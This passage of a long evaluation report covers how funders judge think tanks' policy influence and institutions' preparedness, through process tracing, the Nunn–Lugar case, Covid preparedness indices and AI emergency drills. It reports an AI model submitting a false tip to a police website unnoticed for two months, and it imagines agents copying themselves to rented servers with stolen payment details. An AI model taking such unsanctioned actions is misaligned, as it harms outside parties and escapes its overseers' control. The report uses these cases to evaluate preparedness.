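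The methods help least with the last step, which is to say how much credit the project deserves. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne aim to increase confidence that a project had an effect, not to measure the size of that effect. An evaluator can be 90% sure that a report mattered and still think it mattered very little. In the example, an honest claim might be that the report supplied the definition, but that the bill would have passed anyway with a vaguer one. The think tank could then take most of the credit for the clause containing the definition, but almost none for the law as a whole.

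Tracing influence takes a lot of work. Two experienced evaluators whom Nielsen and Lemire quote could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues" in one study. A think tank with 40 claims of influence should therefore have two or three of them examined properly. The funder should choose which claims, because the think tank will offer its strongest ones.

Itad (2018), an evaluation company, reports the complaint that contribution analysis gives evaluators too little guidance on weighing evidence, so readers cannot tell why one contribution counts as "significant" and another as "small". Evaluators also sensibly revise the theory of change as they learn more, but a theory they keep adjusting will eventually fit almost any evidence. Keeping a dated copy of the first version lets readers see how much the theory changed.

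### What a piece of evidence is worth

Process tracing supplies some of the missing guidance by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, if the report influenced the aide, the aide must have known what was in it before drafting. Passing proves little, because many aides receive reports that they ignore. A smoking gun nearly proves an explanation, but its absence does not rule the explanation out. A draft that repeats the report's unusual wording, including a misprint, would be a smoking gun, but an aide persuaded by the report might well have rewritten everything in legal language.

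BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely find evidence that both confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. People also confuse the two common kinds of evidence. In a guide for EBA (2021), a Swedish committee that studies foreign aid, the author says she saw this confusion so often in workshops that she became more convinced that numbers are needed.

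An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that a report mattered. Suppose the evaluator starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and then finds that the bill copies a definition from the report. The evaluator thinks this was 60% likely if the report mattered and 10% likely if it did not, a ratio of six to one. Multiplying the starting odds by six gives 18 to 7, or 72%.

A friendly official then says in an interview that the report was very useful. Officials often say this about reports that changed nothing, so the evaluator puts the ratio at only 1.2. The odds become 21.6 to 7, or about 75%, little more than three percentage points higher than before the interview.

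The table shows what each piece of evidence would do by itself to the original 30%. All the chances are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the report mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aide had the report before drafting | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |
| The bill copies the definition | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| A friendly official praises the report | 90% | 75% | 34% | 15% |

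The hoop test in the first row mainly eliminates false claims, so it makes sense to run it before spending money on interviews. The third row shows that when an official is expected to praise the report, a failure to praise it is much more informative than praise.

Evaluators can easily misuse this arithmetic by counting the same evidence more than once. If ten friendly interviews with a ratio of 1.2 each were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 6.2, slightly more than the copied definition does. But if the ten officials attended the same launch and talked to one another afterwards, their interviews provide closer to one interview's worth of evidence than ten.

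The chances are guesses, so 72% looks more exact than it is. An evaluator who knew that the one-hour definition was already common among experts might put the ratio for copying at 2 instead of 6 and end up at 46%. The two evaluators could then at least see what they disagreed about and look for earlier uses of the definition. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) draws on research in Uganda to recommend the approach for claims of policy influence, largely because it lets others follow and repeat the reasoning.

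### The report behind the Nunn–Lugar Act

The best-known success story for this kind of work concerns Soviet nuclear weapons. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* recounts it as an example of how much technology policy can achieve. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing and had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, which led to *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991), a study of who would control the arsenal. Shortly before it was published, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged for Ashton Carter to brief the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped to draft their bill, which paid for securing and destroying Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had helped to eliminate 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

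Several parts of this chain are well supported. Carter's role in the drafting is nearly conclusive evidence of some influence on the text. Nunn, the main decision-maker, told a White House forum in 1995 that the report "had an astounding effect". He was well placed to know, but the forum was about how science could make the world more stable, which invited praise for a science project.

Newspapers of the time put the withdrawal of Nunn's earlier plan for Soviet aid later than he remembered. Nunn recalled withdrawing it in late September and hearing Carter's report in early November, which suggests that the idea had been abandoned for over a month when the report revived it. But the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* mentions Harris Wofford's upset election victory as one reason for the plan's defeat, and Wofford won on 5 November. The Senate passed the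 new bill on 25 November, less than three weeks after the earlier plan was defeated. Nunn was still fighting for Soviet aid days before the new bill took shape, so he hardly needed a report to interest him in it.

Carter's own account supports this. In a book written with William Perry, which Muehlhauser quotes, Carter recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place. This evidence is unusually credible because Carter had good reason to remember the briefing as decisive.

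The rival causes of the Nunn-Lugar law are also strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* traces the law to the failed Moscow coup of August 1991 and the disintegration that followed. Lugar told the Senate that the Soviets had offered to dismantle most of their short-range nuclear weapons but lacked the technical means, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*. Officials from the Soviet weapons complex had come to Washington to ask for help, and Republican senator Ted Stevens said in the debate that they had made a very compelling case. Robert Byrd told the Senate that American help would keep weapons off the black market, a danger already evident from the news.

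To weigh these causes, we can ask what changed between the defeat and the 86–8 vote. The coup and the Soviet collapse explain why senators were worried, but both were well under way when the first plan failed. The three changes were that the Soviet officials made their case, the Harvard team presented its study, and the senators narrowed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, the senators now allowed spending only to "demilitarize and denuclearize" the Soviet Union and presented this as national security, not foreign aid. The study's warning that there was no time to wait fit that argument well. But Nunn had just watched a broader plan fail because voters disliked foreign aid, and could have drawn the same conclusion without the study.

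Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* also concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Senate was rushing to finish before it adjourned, and a two-week delay in November could have set the law back by months.

The claim is weakest on warheads. Carter estimated in 1991 that the Soviets could dismantle 2,000 weapons a year without American help. At that rate, the 7,616 warheads on the programme's scorecard would have taken less than four years. The comparison is rough, because the two figures probably cover different types of weapon, but it shows why the law, let alone the report, should not get credit for all of them.

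Judging by the record, the report very probably helped a narrower bill pass in 1991 instead of 1992. An evaluator might give it a quarter of the credit for the earlier passage and the rest to the senators, their staff and the Soviet visitors, though a tenth or a half would also be defensible. Giving the report a generous share of the credit would not settle whether the law did good. A critic at the Cato Institute later attacked the programme as wasteful and dangerous, and answering him requires evidence about what the money bought.

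### Two claims about AI policy

The idea of if-then commitments passed through a similar chain, from policy researchers to AI companies and then into California's SB 53. This suggests that a few researchers shaped a state law.

The order of events fits, since California passed SB 53 two years after Anthropic published its first policy. Public records support both links. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals, which later became METR, with originating the framework that inspired its approach. Companies seldom credit others without reason, although the two organisations were on good terms. In the opening findings of SB 53, legislators wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. That finding would be hard to explain if the companies' policies had played no part.

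The same findings also endorse the principles of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024. California's legislators were therefore trying to regulate advanced AI anyway, and had other advice on how to do it. The researchers can fairly claim to have influenced the form of the law, a published framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to have brought the law about. SB 53 also leaves out their most important proposal, a requirement that a developer stop when its safeguards are not ready.

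The second claim is harder to establish. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved the chances of a good outcome from transformative AI, presumably very slightly in each case. One item was an analysis of the semiconductor supply chain by Saif Khan of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that Muehlhauser's foundation supported. In 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. By then CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of its fellows, Tarun Chhabra, had taken senior technology posts in the White House.

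The claim that CSET's research produced the controls passes a hoop test, since people who knew the research were in a position to use it. But the Trump administration had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to chips and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Officials with Matheny's and Chhabra's views might also have favoured controls if CSET had published nothing. To settle the question, an evaluator would need internal memos showing which options officials considered and where the technical details came from. Until someone obtains them, the evidence that CSET trained people who later held power is stronger than the evidence that one of its reports changed this decision.

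Muehlhauser did not connect most of the other entries on his list to particular decisions, so they cannot be tested. That was reasonable in a blog post about a funder's priorities, but a grantee who wants credit for influence should name the decision, the person who made it and the date.

### What think tanks count instead

Few think tanks trace their influence this way. Bressan and Hoxtell (2023), in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, interviewed think-tank staff around the world for the Global Public Policy Institute, itself a think tank. None claimed to have a measurement system useful in all cases, and only one organisation had ever paid for an external evaluation.

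Bressan and Hoxtell sort the available indicators into four groups:

| Group | What it tracks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | How well the think tank runs | Diversity of funding |
| Activities | What it produces, and whether ideas reach policy documents | Number of workshops |
| Reputational | Its standing among others | Requests for advice from ministries |
| Reach | The size and relevance of its audience | Report downloads |

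Most measures of a project's reach, such as download counts, are easy to collect but provide little evidence of whether it changed a decision. One think tank spent two years on a project whose recommendations few people read, but the incoming Biden administration adopted them as part of its programme. Judged by downloads, the project would have looked like a failure. Overestimating influence is probably a more common error. Bressan and Hoxtell heard of researchers who claimed influence merely because they had been in the room when a policymaker made a decision.

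One organisation that works to end violent conflicts uses a better scale, which distinguishes learning from action. Its staff record whether each activity taught a decision-maker something, changed their opinion or led them to act. But staff rate their own activities, and the organisation accepts that this makes the scores subjective. Having a colleague from another team also rate a random tenth of the entries would show how generously staff rate their own work.

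Research programmes face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *How can a research program influence public policy?*, Jensen, Noles and colleagues evaluated ten years of work at Scotland's Centre of Expertise for Waters, which commissions studies for government bodies. They interviewed staff, researchers and the officials who used the results, held two workshops, and surveyed people connected with 60 projects. They then built a theory of change from the answers, whereas most organisations write one in a meeting before the work starts.

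The survey produced 84 responses about 34 projects. At least one respondent reported some impact for 23 of the projects (68%). Among respondents who knew of an impact, 61% said it included government policy. The most common type of impact was better practice or capacity, which usually meant that people understood a problem better. Only 41% of respondents who reported this type said that an organisation had changed its practices or methods.

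The 68% could be far from the true figure. If none of the 26 projects that nobody described had any impact, the share would fall to 38%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 82%. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check what people told them against actual changes in policy. At one workshop, a participant recalled a regulator saying that they would use a report in a review already under way. An evaluator could have read the review a year later to see whether it used the report.

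The study is more useful on how research reaches officials. Respondents most often credited the centre's project managers, who translated between researchers and government. Of those who said written outputs had helped, 86% pointed to the main report and only 29% to a policy brief, which is relevant to think tanks that put most of their effort into two-page summaries. Projects tended to fail when researchers drifted towards questions suited to academic journals. These are still opinions, but people who worked on a project can judge how it ran better than they can judge whether it changed a law.

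### The case for judging advocates

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubted that standard methods can evaluate advocacy. They wrote that politics is too unpredictable for a campaign's result to reveal much about its quality. A skilful campaign can lose because of an election or a scandal, and a poor one can win by luck. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Many important efforts take decades, and yearly evaluations during that time would find only defeats.

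Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to evaluate advocates more than their campaigns. They said a funder should ask whether an organisation adapts quickly, understands its opponents and has the respect of others in the field. They also advised funders to spread their money across several such organisations.

They are right that one result proves little. In the Nunn–Lugar case, the same senator failed and then succeeded within three weeks. But reputation is a risky guide in a field as small as AI policy, because an organisation can be widely admired for influence that nobody has checked. A few funders supply most of the money, and many of the people who would be asked for an opinion know one another.

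Tracing can provide the missing check if the funder uses it on a sample of claims over several years. Suppose an organisation claims 30 successes in five years and an evaluator picks six at random. If officials in five of the six cases had decided before they heard from the organisation, its reputation deserves less weight, however good its explanation for each case. If all six claims hold up, the funder has a reason to trust the other 24.

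### Shared wins, citations and laws that never passed

Errors in claims of influence are easiest to see when many groups share a victory. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on American states enforcing their own AI laws. Dozens of organisations campaigned against it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If 20 of those organisations each claimed a tenth of the credit, their claims would add up to 200%.

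Some of this double counting is honest. Suppose a law needed both one group's draft and another group's campaign. Each group can truthfully say that the law would not exist without its work, so a funder who supported both and adds up their claims will count two laws. If either group's effort would have been enough, the law would still have passed had one of them done nothing, and the same sum gives zero. A funder therefore needs shares that add up to 100% when dividing credit for a past result, but when deciding whether to support one more group, it needs to know what that group would add to the others.

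A lopsided vote can also draw attention to the wrong moment. The 2025 measure's prospects collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn gave up a compromise she had negotiated with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz. Most senators abandoned the measure shortly afterwards, only once it was clearly lost. An organisation that wants credit should be able to show what it did to influence Blackburn's decision, or to create the opposition that made the compromise hard to defend.

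Officials often choose a policy first and look for supporting research afterwards, so a citation in the final document is weak evidence that the research influenced the decision. Research can also shape a policy without being cited, as when an aide takes an idea from a private briefing. Comparing drafts is more reliable than counting references. If the policy changed after the report arrived, and in the direction the report recommended, the citation is some evidence of influence. If the first draft already contained the policy, officials only used the report to support a choice they had already made.

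Policies that a group prevented usually don't appear in the record. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) includes "the absence of change" among the outcomes that an evaluator can trace. But a group that privately persuades a minister to drop a bad idea has no new law to cite as evidence, and may have promised not to mention the conversation. Evaluators who count only new laws will therefore favour groups that propose policies over groups that stop them.

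The opposite danger is that a group may claim credit for preventing a policy that was never going to happen. Evaluators should ask for proof that the policy was seriously considered, such as a draft bill, a budget line or a minister's speech, and for evidence of when and why it was dropped. A group can make this much easier by writing a dated note when it begins to oppose a policy, recording who supports the policy and how likely it seems to pass. An outsider's estimate is better, because the group has an interest in making the threat look serious. If the outsider gave the policy a 10% chance in March and it was dropped by June, the group prevented very little, even if its account of its meetings with the minister is accurate.

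## Measuring whether institutions are better prepared

A ministry can adopt a think tank's emergency plan and still be no better at handling an emergency. The night shift may never have opened the plan, or the plan may depend on specialists the ministry has not hired. After tracing the decision to adopt the plan back to the think tank, an evaluator still has to find out whether the ministry is better prepared.

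It helps to distinguish activity, ability and outcome. Activity is what an institution has done to prepare, such as writing a plan. Ability is whether its staff can carry the plan out. Outcome is whether people suffer less harm. For example, buying a backup generator is an activity for a hospital. If the generator starts when engineers cut the mains supply in a test, the hospital has the ability to cope with a power cut. If patients on ventilators survive a real power cut, the outcome is better too.

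Although activity is easiest to count, outcomes matter most, and a few calm years provide almost no evidence about whether AI preparations work. Pandemic preparations can be tested better, because experts scored nearly every country's preparedness shortly before Covid.

### The 2019 ranking

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries out of 100 in six areas: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes the quality of government, inequality and public trust. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while Singapore came 24th and China 51st, according to *Health system resilience and pandemic response*. The average score was 40.2, and NTI warned in its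 launch statement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), that no country was fully prepared.

The American death rate from Covid was more than twice the global average, according to *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The GHS Index's staff had already defended their ranking of the United States in *The U.S. and COVID-19*, in April 2020. They pointed out that the country had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. They had also used public information about national capacities, which left out how individual states tested people and reported cases.

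That is a fair defence of the details, but it also shows a problem with the total score, which let excellent laboratories make up for public distrust of the government. In a real epidemic they cannot, because a test is of little use if people ignore the result.

### Did higher-scoring countries have fewer deaths?

An evaluator who compared the Global Health Security index with Covid deaths in the summer of 2020 would have judged it a poor guide to preparedness, while one who waited a year would have reached the opposite conclusion. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores had somewhat more reported deaths per million in the first half of 2020, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed Britain and the major EU countries for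 longer. The correlation in those countries was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had vanished by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores now went with lower death rates.

Reported deaths also make well-prepared countries look worse than they are. A country with good laboratories and registries records more of its Covid deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die of Covid. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the two effects. For each 10% increase in the index, reported death rates after 300 days were 3% higher. After a correction for uncounted deaths they were 7% lower, and after a further correction for age they were 10% lower. Only the last figure was statistically significant, and only barely.

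Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, also corrected for both problems, and their main results favour the index. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which do not depend on anyone diagnosing Covid. To correct for age, they asked how many deaths each country would have had if its people had died at American rates:

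ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American Covid death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

Suppose the American death rate were 1% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else. At those rates, expected deaths would be 240 per 100,000 in a country with 20% of people over 65, and about 98 in a country with 5% over 65. If the older country had 200 deaths per 100,000 and the younger one 150, the older country would look worse by the raw death rate. But its ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 0.83, compared with 1.54 for the younger country.

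Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this correction and −0.39 after it. In a model that also adjusted for national income, a score ten points higher on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.42 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

This result warrants some caution. Ledesma and colleagues did not find the same relationship when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Their main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, which its makers had updated after the pandemic began. Some of the researchers also worked for NTI, which helps produce the index, as the index's makers acknowledged when they publicised the study.

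Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, although they too corrected for age and under-reporting and used data from the same modelling institute. They studied 177 countries and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died. None of the 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful relationship with either, but higher trust in other people and in government was associated with fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 13%.

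The two teams probably disagree partly because Bollyky and colleagues first adjusted for many more differences between countries, including air pollution, body weight and how many people live near sea level. Such adjustments remove misleading differences but can hide part of a real effect. If rich countries have fewer deaths partly because they can afford to prepare, adjusting for income hides some of the benefit of preparing. Both teams also used modelled death counts for countries with poor records. A model that uses a country's other characteristics to estimate deaths may create or hide a link between deaths and preparedness.

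*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of that problem by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. This suggests that much of the overall pattern came from rich countries having both higher scores and fewer excess deaths. It does not prove that preparedness was useless, because splitting a sample of 59 makes any real effect harder to detect.

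Geography also mattered. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes their 2025 study, which used pre-pandemic index scores and adjusted for income and corruption. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. Among 47 islands, they found no meaningful relationship between scores and excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because they could control their borders. The study counted Britain, which ranked second on the index, as an island, so on their evidence its rank did not predict how it would fare.

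Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences, but the results are no clearer. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two indices of American states in three periods of 2020. Higher scores were associated with more reported deaths in the first period, and higher scores on one index were associated with fewer excess deaths in the second. There were no other significant relationships.

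Taken together, the studies make it likely that countries with higher scores did somewhat better once researchers counted deaths properly. They give much less reason to credit pandemic planning. Ledesma and colleagues also compared age-adjusted excess deaths with the separate parts of the index, before allowing for income:

| What the index scored | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
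| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last two figures are indistinguishable from zero, and the figure for emergency plans fails the stricter test the researchers used to account for their many comparisons. Plans and exercises may still save lives. The index's makers worked from public documents, which can show that a country held an exercise but seldom how well its staff performed. Their scores therefore mostly measured activity, which turned out to be a poor guide.

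### Britain rehearsed for flu

Three years before Britain came second in the index, its officials found that it was not ready for a flu pandemic. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons spent three days rehearsing for one in Exercise Cygnus. In the scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died. Participants mostly worked from their usual desks and fed information to four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

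Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the command structure was sound but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on what staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The 2011 national strategy referred to some plans or organisations that no longer existed. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could look after them.

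The report on Exercise Cygnus listed 22 lessons. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that ministers accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Yet Hallett (2024) found in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the government had failed to learn enough from past exercises and outbreaks. Both statements can be true, because a department can take a recommendation forward by setting up a working group. To find out whether it has fixed the problem, someone has to run the same test again.

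Hallett also concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had a single pandemic strategy, for flu, and virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. Most of all, they needed a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly. Cygnus was unlikely to reveal that gap because its scenario began in the seventh week of Britain's response, when it was too late to contain the disease. A vaccine was already on order, and the exercise covered only treatment and the growing strain on services.

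In February 2016, British health officials ran an exercise on MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, as Covid is. The follow-up actions included a tool for collecting live data on patients' contacts and a briefing on what Britain could learn from South Korea. Officials had therefore prepared for roughly the right disease and asked for some of the right things, but four years later the country still had no tracing system that it could scale up.

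Evaluators should test an AI emergency plan on an emergency its writers did not have in mind. If the writers planned for a model copying itself to rented servers, the test could involve a stolen model or an AI system that gives hospitals subtly wrong advice. Evaluators should also check that people can object. Hallett found that British advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice.

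The inquiry said each government should publish the findings of an exercise within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The Cygnus report took nine months to write and was not officially released to the public until 2020. REHIS, a Scottish environmental health institute, reported that the inquiry also wanted a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. That interval may be sensible for disease, but AI changes too quickly for a test from 2023 to be a good guide to preparedness in 2026.

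### What the AI indices count

Most measures of preparedness for AI have the same weakness as the health index. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined them in its 2026 report *Measuring Up*. It found that governments tend to record whether organisations have published principles, completed risk assessments or adopted governance tools, but have little evidence on whether these steps work (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Much of the information also comes from organisations assessing themselves, so the institute wants independent audits and continuous monitoring.

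The institute would rather measure whether governance reduces harm, protects rights and builds public trust. This works well for everyday uses of AI. For example, a welfare department could count wrongful benefit refusals before and after it introduces a new check. It works less well for rare emergencies, because there may be none to count. Even counts of common harms can mislead, as counts of Covid deaths did. A country that starts looking for AI incidents will find more of them, and public trust may fall as a result, even though the country has become safer.

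International indices mostly measure how well a country could use AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, ranks governments mainly on how ready they are to use AI in public services. Both are useful to an economics ministry, but a country could score well on both without having anyone on duty who could order a dangerous AI system disconnected.

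Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, examined IMF, OECD and World Bank indicators for the United States, China and France. He found that they provide a good deal of information about resources but hardly any about whether an institution can correct a mistake or stop using a system. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A ministry may have the right to leave a cloud provider but first need to rewrite software, move large amounts of data and retrain its staff. Evaluators could check this by asking the ministry to run one service for a day without its usual supplier. Tran also points out that missing evidence leaves an ability unknown and does not show that it is absent, a point index-makers often forget.

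The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies instead of countries. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts study each company's published policies and questionnaire answers, then grade it in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

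Such grades help identify missing policies and put some pressure on companies to write them. Companies also score higher for being open, so one with good but secret security may score lower than one with weaker security and better documents. Reviewers also cannot tell from a policy whether an engineer would notice a misbehaving agent outside working hours.

### Testing ability directly

The planners of Cygnus first contacted likely participants nine months in advance, and some organisations wrote their plans in the months before the exercise. The notice probably did some good, but it meant the exercise tested organisations that had just been preparing. An unannounced drill better shows how prepared organisations are on an ordinary day.

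Suppose an evaluator wants to know how quickly a government would react to an AI agent renting servers with stolen payment details. A few people secretly agree to run a drill, including a manager at a cloud company, who sends the government a realistic warning. Observers record when someone first recognises the problem, when the warning reaches an official with authority, when that official gives an order, and when staff carry it out on a test machine. One person must be able to stop the drill at once if a real emergency begins or somebody is about to disconnect a real service.

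The evaluator should set the pass mark beforehand, based on the danger. If the agent could copy itself abroad in six hours, a government that takes eight hours has failed, even if it took 20 the year before. Averages can hide the result that matters. If four drills take 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes and a fifth, on a public holiday, takes nine hours, the median is only 20 minutes, even though an attacker could choose to act on a holiday.

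A few successful drills are weak evidence of a low failure rate. A department that passes five drills out of five could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to pass 29 in a row to show that it fails less than 10% of the time. A department can't hold 29 exercises the size of Cygnus, but it could easily test 29 times whether a warning reaches the right person.

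Drills can also show whether a particular programme caused an improvement. Suppose a government has eight agencies to train and can afford to train four this year. It chooses the four at random and drills all eight before and after the training. If the trained agencies cut their average response time from six hours to two, while the untrained agencies go from six to five, the programme probably saved about three hours. With so few agencies, luck could still explain some of the difference. If training had no effect, the four largest improvements would all be in trained agencies one time in 70.

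Some abilities are too large or too dangerous to test in drills, so evaluators also need outsiders to challenge an institution's beliefs about itself. In 2026, Britain's National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and a red team, a group whose job is to find faults, challenged it for the first time, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The Cabinet Office led the assessment with help from the Government Office for Science.

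The assessment improves on counting plans because it concerns what the government can do. The red team is a sensible response to the groupthink that Hallett described. But the 23 capabilities cover emergencies in general, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no body is responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require across departments. A red team can also be too polite, particularly if it reports to the officials whose work it criticises. The government could test the red team by putting five deliberate errors in the draft. If it found only one, its approval of the rest would be weak evidence that the rest is sound.

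### Two events in 2026

Real incidents test institutions without a planned drill. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

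Two months is a poor result for a company that had received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a year earlier. It shows that Anthropic's model could act on an outside website without the company promptly finding out and telling those affected. The police were no safeguard either, because the tip was marked as spam. That kept the tip from misleading detectives, but also made anyone less likely to ask who had sent it.

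The case does not show how Anthropic would handle a serious incident. One false tip is easy to overlook, but the victims of an attack on a hospital would complain within minutes. It also does not show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, because a company that never looks for such incidents has none to disclose. The two-month figure combines the time taken to notice the tip with the time taken to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first, while a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the second.

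Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes a repeat during testing less likely but does not make the company quicker to notice what its models do elsewhere. An evaluator could measure how quickly it notices by having a model take a similar but harmless action on a website set up for the purpose and counting the days until somebody spots it.

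The second event went better. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that they had told the American government first and were withholding their methods. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery, according to *The Record*'s *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

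So two rival companies were able to warn a government in private, and at least one ally heard as well. Officials could also recommend the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers and which the weaknesses do not affect. Preparing for one threat had helped against another, something British pandemic planners had failed to achieve.

But a warning is only an early step. The announcement leaves out how long the companies knew before they told anyone, and how many countries learned of the problem only when the public did. Both companies had good reasons to cooperate, since they could take credit for a discovery and had done nothing wrong. They might be slower to report that one of their own models had escaped. No one has yet shown that the networks are safer, either. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. For governments,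 the best measure of progress is the share of sensitive systems that have switched by a stated date.

### A scorecard

An evaluator can record this evidence on one page. Each entry for ability or outcome should give the result, the date and who ran the test. If nobody has run a test, the entry should read "untested", not zero. The evaluator should report the weakest row instead of an average, because a government that notices a danger in minutes but has no power to act will still fail. An institution that can fill in only the activity column is in roughly the same position as Britain in 2019.

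| Question | Activity | Ability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would anyone notice? | Monitoring and a hotline exist | Hours to notice a planted signal | Hours to notice real incidents |
| Would someone decide? | The plan names a lead official | Hours from warning to order in an unannounced drill | Hours from warning to order in real incidents |
| Could staff carry out the order? | The legal power exists | Staff disconnect a test system in time | Damage in real incidents, compared with similar ones elsewhere |
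| Would the plan survive a surprise? | The plan covers several threats | Staff pass a drill on a threat it leaves out | Performance in an emergency that nobody planned for |
| Does the institution learn? | Each lesson has an owner and a deadline | Staff pass a drill that they once failed | The same failure does not happen again |

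## Estimating how much risk a programme removes for its cost

A funder can compare programmes by estimating how much risk each one removes and dividing that by its cost. This matters because a programme may achieve its aim, such as cutting a government's response time from six hours to two, when the same money might have reduced the risk of catastrophe more elsewhere. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are mostly guesses, and the result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

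### A worked estimate

Suppose a think tank asks for $2 million to promote a law that requires outside testing of advanced AI models. The funder starts with three guesses, all invented here:

| Input | Guess |
|---|---|
| How much the programme raises the chance that the law passes | 5 percentage points |
| Risk of an AI catastrophe without the law | 5% |
| Share of that risk the law would remove | 1% |

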